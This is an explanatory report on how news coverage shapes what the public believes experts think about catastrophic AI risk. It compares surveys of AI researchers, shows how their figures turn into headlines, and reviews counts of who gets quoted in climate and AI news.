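# How media framing of expert disagreement on AI risk shapes public and policy judgment

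## How news reports carry expert opinion to the public

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Few people read research on the subject or know anyone who works in the field, so most learn what experts think from news reports. What they learn depends on whom journalists quote, how they introduce those people and how they present their disagreements.

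In October 2025 The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) gave the tally, three out of five saying no, before the experts' answers.

A reader can infer very little about the field from these five answers. Even if the editors had drawn the five names at random from a complete list of AI researchers, three noes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with anywhere from about 15% to about 95% of researchers answering no. In fact, the editors chose the five people, all with posts in Australia, and the article gives no reason for choosing them.

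The tally also leaves out the five respondents' reasoning. In the article by Snoswell and colleagues, one respondent who answered no concedes that "perhaps AI does pose an existential threat", but blames the humans who write, fund and regulate it. One who answered yes worries more about people destroying civilisation with AI than about AI taking over. These two more or less agree, but gave opposite answers because one counted human misuse as a risk from AI and the other did not. Another respondent answered no, citing a lack of evidence that a devastating superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) is coming any time soon, but would not rule out a breakthrough.

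Other outlets then republished the piece. A New Zealand site ran it as *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*, though neither of those two experts had said this, and one wrote that catastrophe "isn't inevitable". Startup Daily reported in the headline of *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) that 60% had said no, which makes five people's answers sound like survey results. Presenting the same five answers as a warning in one headline and as reassurance in another is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede.

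### The chain from experts to policy preferences

Actual expert opinion is the distribution of views across a defined group of experts, as far as surveys can measure it. Journalists pass on a selection of these views, and reported expert opinion is the distribution across the experts they quote or describe. People form their own belief about the distribution of expert views, called perceived expert opinion, from these reports and from films, podcasts and friends. If a claim is specific enough, researchers can reduce this belief to one number, perceived consensus, which is the share of experts a person believes agree with the claim. This perception may affect what the person believes about the risk, which may in turn affect which policies they support.

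The idea is narrower than the familiar one that news influences opinion. Communication researchers have long described the media as agenda setters, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on earlier work to argue that coverage matters most for novel technologies like AI. But coverage can frighten or reassure people without changing what they think experts believe. For example, a vivid story about a rogue machine may frighten readers without mentioning any experts.

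News reports can distort expert opinion through their choice of which views to include. A famous person's view makes a story more easily than a survey average does, and it usually comes with an authority cue, a sign of standing such as a prize, title or employer that people use to decide whom to believe. The Conversation's introduction, for example, presents the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate and the "godfather of AI" before giving his estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. The median from surveys of machine-learning researchers, about 5% for this century, appears only in one respondent's answer.

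Balanced coverage can also distort expert opinion. False balance means giving opposing views similar weight when expert opinion or evidence lies mostly on one side. In *A dangerous balancing act*, Grimes (2019) gives the example of British reporters who treated a very weak claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as if it deserved as much coverage as the abundant evidence that the vaccine is safe. By 2000, Grimes writes, a tenth of British science stories were about the vaccine, and journalists who did not specialise in science wrote more than 80% of them. Vaccination fell markedly, and Grimes blames the coverage. That is plausible, but the sequence of events alone cannot show how much of the fall the coverage caused.

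Experts also soften what they tell reporters. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), an article that otherwise argues against Coxon's conclusions. If Coxon is right, a reporter could quote a representative set of insiders and still misreport what they believe.

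Even an accurate report can give readers the wrong impression of expert opinion. Much of the problem comes from p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, such as Hinton's 10–20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The same article lists estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such a list shows readers the extremes but not where most researchers stand between them.

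According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand in a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a level of risk that nobody would accept from an aircraft. A hurried reader can also confuse the statement that the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance with the statement that 5% of researchers expect it.

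Communicators sometimes try to correct what people think experts believe directly, with a consensus message, which states what share of experts agree on a claim, such as "Nine in ten doctors agree that this vaccine is safe." Startup Daily's 60% figure has the same form but is based on only five people.

Readers who learn accurately what experts think may still not agree with them. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. A reader who accepts this argument could know exactly what laboratory researchers fear and be no more afraid. Disagreement among experts may also affect how the public responds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that it contributes to the public's conflicted reception of AI, and cites polls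 on jobs, trust and governance. Those polls show that the public is divided, but they cannot establish that hearing experts disagree caused the division.

Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten can still disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, to require more testing, or to let a company they trust build it before one they don't. Support for restrictions can also grow for reasons unrelated to beliefs about catastrophe. Axios notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction entered mainstream conversation.

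### Two opposite charges

Critics of AI coverage tend to agree that reported opinion differs from actual opinion. They disagree about the direction.

On one account, a few famous people and laboratory insiders make extinction look like the field's main worry. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices", in which little is heard from the scientists who work directly on the technology. The group, at University College London, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their views, and only about 3% of those who named the one thing that worried them most chose existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of those answers, calls the results a "clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

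The philosopher Émile Torres, who also makes this charge of exaggeration, complains in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that major outlets keep giving a platform to members of the TESCREAL movement while many journalists know little about its worldview. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, uses the acronym for a cluster of futurist philosophies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises a complaint about an "AI panic" from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who makes the same charge and argues that stories about possible extinction divert readers from existing discrimination, inequality and environmental damage.

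The opposite charge is that news reports make a widely held worry look marginal by quoting company reassurances and pairing worried experts with sceptics. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, made this case in *The media reckons with AGI*, a set of expectations for journalism in 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Hashim writes that if you mention it to most journalists, "you'll get an eyeroll and a scoff", and that they take it for a marketing stunt. People inside the companies take it seriously, as do independent scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hashim fears a repeat of climate coverage, where reporters kept presenting two sides for decades after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988. Filan (2025) likewise described a disconnect between journalists'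 and AI researchers' views when introducing an interview with Hashim soon afterwards, *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. Hashim's remedies include more funding for AI reporting, which Hashim's employer provides.

Both camps accuse the press of false balance, and each assumes that the weight of expertise is on its side. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* objects to a documentary that places Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write the fan fiction but has also spent decades writing about the dangers of advanced AI, and the choice of description cues readers to discount that experience.

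The charges are less contradictory than they sound, because they mostly concern different claims. O'Donovan and colleagues asked which risk researchers worry about most. Hashim complains that journalists dismiss the prospect of AGI, and with it the risks that many experts attach to it. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance, so coverage could exaggerate how often researchers put extinction first while playing down how many consider it possible. Karanam grants that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about keeping future AI under control. The Reuters Institute reports that several studies find AI coverage to be led by industry overall, but this doesn't do much to support either charge, because the reassurance comes from industry and so does much of the alarm.

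### A finding and a forecast

Hashim's comparison to climate change, the subject of much of the research on false balance, is natural but applies only partly to AI risk. The finding that human activity is warming the planet concerns the past and present. It rests on measurements that other scientists can check, and Grimes can say that researchers are virtually in agreement. A critic can therefore compare a news report with the evidence as well as with expert opinion.

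Forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe are about systems that nobody has built. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In Grimes's clearest cases of false balance, one side has abundant evidence and the other has none, which is seldom true of these forecasts. Coverage therefore has to be compared with the spread of expert opinion instead. If experts are divided, a report that presents them as divided is accurate.

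The distinction between findings and forecasts is not perfectly clean, because climate scientists also make forecasts and some claims about AI are findings. For instance, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. A journalist who sets that judgment against someone's estimate of a 20% chance of losing control in the coming decades is presenting two statements as a dispute when both could be true.

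AI also lacks an agreed list of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing register of AI researchers to sample from, so they collected names from 43,325 papers, whose authors included engineers applying AI in other fields and social scientists studying it. Publishing such a paper may not qualify someone to judge the odds of extinction. Marcus trusts insiders like Coxon to report what their colleagues think, but sees less reason to trust them on how the world works outside their technical specialism. On that view, the experts on extinction would have to include people who understand war.

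O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted answering one such survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged baseless speculation without naming a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. Grace's argument is stronger for the study of news coverage, because reporters will keep telling the public what AI researchers believe, and a survey can check those claims even if no researcher can predict the future.

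### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys of researchers measure what they think, though the results depend on whom the surveyors invited, who replied and how they worded the question. Counting the people journalists quote shows which opinions get reported, but doesn't measure what readers took from the quotations. Comparing a survey with a count is the most direct test of the two charges, provided that both cover the same claim and the same group of experts.

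Opinion polls can record what people think experts believe, what they believe themselves and which policies they prefer. When the figures move after a week of alarming headlines, as in September 2026, a poll cannot separate the effect of the headlines from that of other events that week. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a report, for example with or without an opposing sceptic or a mention of the expert's Nobel prize, so any difference beyond chance in their answers comes from the text. But the setting is artificial, since participants typically read one short piece and answer questions minutes later, and much of this work concerns climate or vaccines rather than AI. Hearings, speeches and bills show which experts politicians heard and cited, but rarely whether a politician would have voted differently without them.

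## Surveys of what AI researchers think about catastrophic risk

The evidence on expert opinion about catastrophic AI risk comes from a handful of surveys that seem, at first, to contradict each other. In one, roughly four in ten AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while in another, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern. Press critics on each side can therefore cite a survey in their favour.

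### Asking for a probability

The high figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses between 5 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15% among working addresses.

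All respondents received one general question. They had to assume that someone eventually builds machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10%.

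Each person also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The largest group, 1,321 people, gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, and 47% of the group said 10% or more. Another 655 people considered the same outcome within the next 100 years, and 41% said 10% or more. The remaining 661 considered only cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and 51% said 10% or more.

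Loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and one result is below half and the other above it, so the median jumps from 5% to 10%. A reporter who looked only at the medians could write that the risk had doubled.

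"About 40%" therefore stands for a range of 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. It does not mean that 40% of researchers expect a catastrophe. In the same survey, 68% thought such machines were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, though almost half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The final version of the paper came out in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. At the start of 2026, the newest posts about the survey on the AI Impacts blog were a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a Q&A about method, with no sign of a later round.

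### Asking for the greatest worry

The low figure comes from the University College London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, without offering payment, and published their results in March 2026. Their reported response rate of 7.6% corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

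The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people replied in their own words. The team sorted the replies into 51 categories, with up to three per reply. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

The 3% figure depends on how finely the team divided the replies. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Added to existential risk, these come to at most 12%, which would top the list. But anyone who merges those categories should also merge malicious use with misuse, and that pair could reach 20%. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus may well have been counted under malicious use, even though mass death from such a virus would be a catastrophic risk. The 3%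 is best read as the share who wrote more or less explicitly about extinction or rogue AI, and no regrouping would turn it into a majority.

The London team also asked how the risks and benefits compare. 87% said that the benefits outweigh the risks or that the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. Because the 87% combines two answers, it would be wrong to report that 87% of researchers think the benefits outweigh the risks.

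Hashim complains that journalists scoff at artificial general intelligence. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team did not define it for them. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. A reporter is out of step with the field if they dismiss the idea as a marketing stunt or treat it as settled that current approaches will get there.

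### How 3% and 40% can both be true

Imagine 100 researchers who answer both kinds of question. Forty of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. One of the forty thinks that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe at some point this century, and is also nearly certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election. Asked for one worry, this person writes "misinformation". If 36 others reason in a similar way about jobs, surveillance or cybercrime, the answers look like this:

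| | Names catastrophe as greatest worry | Names something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the chance at 10% or more | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Puts the chance below 10% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

"Only 3% of AI researchers worry most about catastrophe" and "40% of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" both accurately describe these 100 people. If 87 of them also say that AI's benefits at least match its risks, then at least 27 of the 40 who see that chance of catastrophe must have said so, because only 13 people gave a different answer.

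The overlap is unknown because neither team asked its respondents the other team's question. But Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and the ranking closely resembles the London one. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. For AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. Evidently, researchers can give extinction a sizeable probability in one part of a survey and rank misinformation first in another.

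### Smaller and newer surveys

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted, to learn why experts disagree so much. Most of those contacted were authors from one large machine-learning conference, and most of the safety researchers who took part came from a single fellowship programme. Field does not give exact dates for the survey.

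Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a person can think that a risk deserves researchers' concern and also that it is generally overstated.

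Field then tested how well the respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of, or knew only by name, instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Field overstates the unfamiliarity in the abstract by writing that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

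The least worried respondents also tended to be the least familiar with these concepts, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to seek out the literature. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the reading would probably have had more effect, although a single passage is not much to read. Also, 41% of the respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a topic from machine-learning courses, so unfamiliarity with specialist terms is not limited to safety.

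The most recent large study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 20% took part. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

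The experts considered 24 AI risks, each rating only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Assuming governments and organisations took no new measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The average for that risk fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective measures were in place.

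These percentages are much higher than those from AI Impacts, despite covering a much shorter period, mainly because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore give 20% while expecting nobody to die. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn against adding up the percentages for the 18 risks, since the catastrophes probably overlap.

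Each Delphi expert, whatever their specialism, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of the experts, only about twice the 12.5% that each of the 24 risks would have received if the choices had been spread evenly. The panel therefore gave high probabilities while differing on which risks concerned them most, much as in the example of the 100 researchers.

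An April 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI overall and still be dissatisfied with the current rules, and their optimism doesn't show much about how likely they think a catastrophe is. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits.

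### From question to headline

Each question supports a different headline. The headlines below are illustrations, and every one of them would be accurate:

| Survey | Question | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 47% said 10% or more | Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk of disaster for humanity |
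| Grace and colleagues | How far do people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research? | 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" | Most AI researchers blame AI fears largely on misunderstanding |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% said existential risk | Few AI researchers worry most about extinction |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | How do risks and benefits compare? | 87% said benefits are greater or equal | AI's benefits at least match its risks, say most researchers |
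| Field | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed | Three in four AI experts want colleagues to take catastrophe seriously |
| Field | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed | Four in ten AI experts say catastrophe talk is overblown |
| Saeri and colleagues | How severe will each of 24 risks be by 2030? | 18 averaged at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | Experts see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from most AI risks |

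The last headline would mislead most readers, who would probably not guess that a large financial loss counts as catastrophic. The project's own website has the same problem. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* begins its list of findings with the claim that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and defines catastrophic outcomes further down.

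Actual news coverage has simplified the numbers further. When AI Impacts released its results in January 2024, Scientific American reported that the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% figure was the middle answer in a very wide spread, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. TIME wrote in *Katja Grace*, its profile of the survey's leader, that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 70% of them had said that society should give it more priority than it does now.

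### The dispute over method

Most of the people these teams contacted never answered. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the surveys overstate alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, seeing it as one more request for work from strangers. Mitchell suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

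Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who responded. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and they offered $50, which had raised participation in a pilot. They also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the usual rate, but those who did respond held similar views to the rest, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% overall. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

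Comparing citations and employers answers Mitchell's point about seniority well, but it answers Dietterich less well, because it cannot show whether, among equally senior people, the worried ones replied more often. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, so overrepresenting interested people would raise the results. In the extreme and implausible case that every researcher who did not reply would have said less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% of respondents to about 7% of those invited.

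Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the event. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, while the paper puts the mean among AI researchers at 16.2%. The audience was not a sample of experts, and the wording and year also differed, but people who attend an event about extinction are plainly not typical. The Delphi study, with its public sign-up form, is more exposed to this problem than the AI Impacts survey, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The London team also acknowledges some self-selection, and its survey had the lowest response rate of the four.

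Dietterich also objects to the wording of some AI Impacts questions, which tell respondents to assume that someone will build machines that outperform humans at everything. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The objection is fair for the general question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction, as worded, don't include the assumption, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more was slightly higher for them than for the general question.

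Wording does affect answers in other ways. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. It didn't reach 50% until 2116 when they asked about every occupation, although the two achievements are nearly the same. They also cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that such examples don't affect their estimates.

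Asking researchers whether they agree with a statement, instead of asking for a probability, does not remove the difficulty. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, also cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that it is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% might answer either way, depending on what "plausible" means to them. The London team's open question has the opposite weakness from a question that asks for probabilities. It lets people raise any subject, but it does not record their second-greatest worry.

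Some critics also distrust the researchers who run the surveys. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace told Scientific American that this suspicion is hard to dispel, but noted that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. The other teams have commitments too. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI safety field for putting speculative risks first, and a fellowship in AI safety funded Field's study. These commitments may help explain why one team asked for a probability of extinction and another for a single worry, but they don't make the answers false.

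### Which experts?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and they treat the wide disagreement among respondents as a sign that many must be wrong. Other groups may have more expertise in judging the size of the danger.

In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. Two newspapers could therefore report expert estimates that differ more than tenfold because they asked different experts.

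Researchers who publish machine-learning papers understand how the systems work, but most of them specialise in something other than risk, as Field's vocabulary test shows. Safety specialists know the arguments, but many presumably chose the subject because it worried them. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers and 3.6 among industry engineers on a scale from 1 to 5, though there were only about ten safety researchers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Mitchell would also include researchers who publish at AI ethics conferences, which AI Impacts left out.

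No choice between these groups is neutral, so a reporter has to say which one a figure describes. Most researchers who publish machine-learning papers give an extinction-level outcome at least a 5% chance, and most also expect AI to do more good than harm. A report misrepresents them if it treats extinction as a fringe concern or as their main worry. Quoting a worried researcher alongside an unworried one is not false balance in this field, at least when the dispute is over how likely catastrophe is.

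### Old answers, new systems

Nearly all of this evidence predates the AI systems of 2026. The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and that AI agents had found it.

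Researchers have not necessarily become more worried since. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it. The date at which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, while the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median estimate for such an outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

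The best way to follow such changes would be to ask the same panel the same questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, in which the panel returned to a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier wave, in which experts and superforecasters mostly predicted similar progress, though the experts tended to expect more where they differed.

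## Counts of who is quoted in climate, health and AI news

Communication researchers use content analysis to find out which experts people see in the news. They collect articles and count who appears in them and what positions those people take. Researchers have done this longest for climate coverage. There are a handful of counts for AI coverage, and none was designed to test whether journalists exaggerate or play down experts' fears of catastrophe.

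### How content analysis works

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched databases for articles containing "global warming" in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal from 1988 to 2002. They excluded editorials, letters and columns, whose writers are free to take sides. From the remaining 3,543 news stories, they drew 636 at regular intervals. Years with heavy coverage supplied more of the sample, so they count for more in the results.

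Coders then read each article and categorized it by written rules. Boykoff and Boykoff classed a story as "balanced" if it gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it.

Researchers who code the people in a story must also decide how often to count them. Suppose ten articles each quote the same chief executive once and a different academic once. The executive appears in 100% of the articles and supplies 50% of the quotations, but only one of the eleven people quoted (9%) works in industry. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be used in a headline.

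Because coders have to use judgement, researchers usually ask two people to code the same articles separately. The share of articles on which they agree can overstate how reliable the coding is. If nine in ten articles belong in one category, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the coders' disagreement by the disagreement that guessing would produce, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means the coders did no better than guessing, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

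In a later climate study, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues had two people code every article. The pairs disagreed on about 10% of articles, compared with about 55% if they had guessed. This gives an alpha of 0.81, which most researchers in the field would accept.

Coders can agree with each other even when their categories don't make sense. Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how newspapers covered decisions about what to do about climate change, and counted a story as biased if it balanced calls for mandatory action against calls for a voluntary approach. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their main finding, objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether governments should make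 companies cut emissions also depends on costs and values. Coders of AI coverage would make the same mistake if they treated a call to ban superintelligence as a statement about how likely catastrophe is.

Some recent studies cover too many articles for people to read. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort tens of thousands of AI harms described in the news into seven categories. The researchers first sorted 300 by hand and compared the model's answers with their own. The model scored 0.90, where 1 means it missed nothing and put nothing in the wrong category.

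### Climate coverage

Of Boykoff and Boykoff's 636 stories, 340 dealt with the causes of warming, and 53% of those were balanced. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 58%, so "most coverage" is slightly too strong. The conclusion holds either way, because about half of the stories presented the causes as evenly disputed even though reports from the UN's climate panel had by then attributed part of the warming to humans with growing confidence. The difference between the newspapers and the science was statistically significant in every year from 1990 onwards.

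Another 35% of the stories gave both views but emphasised the human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff considered these the closest match to the science. By their standard, a reporter could quote a sceptic without creating false balance, provided the story made clear which view the evidence supported.

McAllister and colleagues repeated the exercise with articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 4,856 articles they coded, 2,662 took a position on the causes of climate change.

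| How the article treats the causes of warming | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Favours human influence | 41.2% | 90.1% |
| Gives both views roughly equal weight | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Favours doubt about human influence | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the later study added four countries, dropped two of the original newspapers, changed the wording of the categories and included letters and editorials. But these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 53% to 6%. The remaining inaccurate coverage was more common in some conservative papers, such as Canada's National Post and Britain's Daily Mail.

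McAllister and colleagues found that other publications had cited the 2004 study more than 800 times since 2016, often as evidence that newspapers still had the problem, even though coverage had changed. Critics of AI coverage who cite the climate case as proof of journalists' habits are mostly describing newspapers of the 1990s.

In *Beyond false balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) combined an analysis of climate articles from 2011 and 2012 with a survey of the journalists who wrote them. They found that reporters still quoted contrarians, the researchers' term for people who publicly reject the main findings of climate science. But reporters had moved towards interpreting the dispute for their readers, often explaining in the same article why scientists reject the contrarian's claim. Contrarian views went largely unchallenged only in certain niches, which the researchers linked to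 right-leaning outlets, national politics and the journalists' own doubts.

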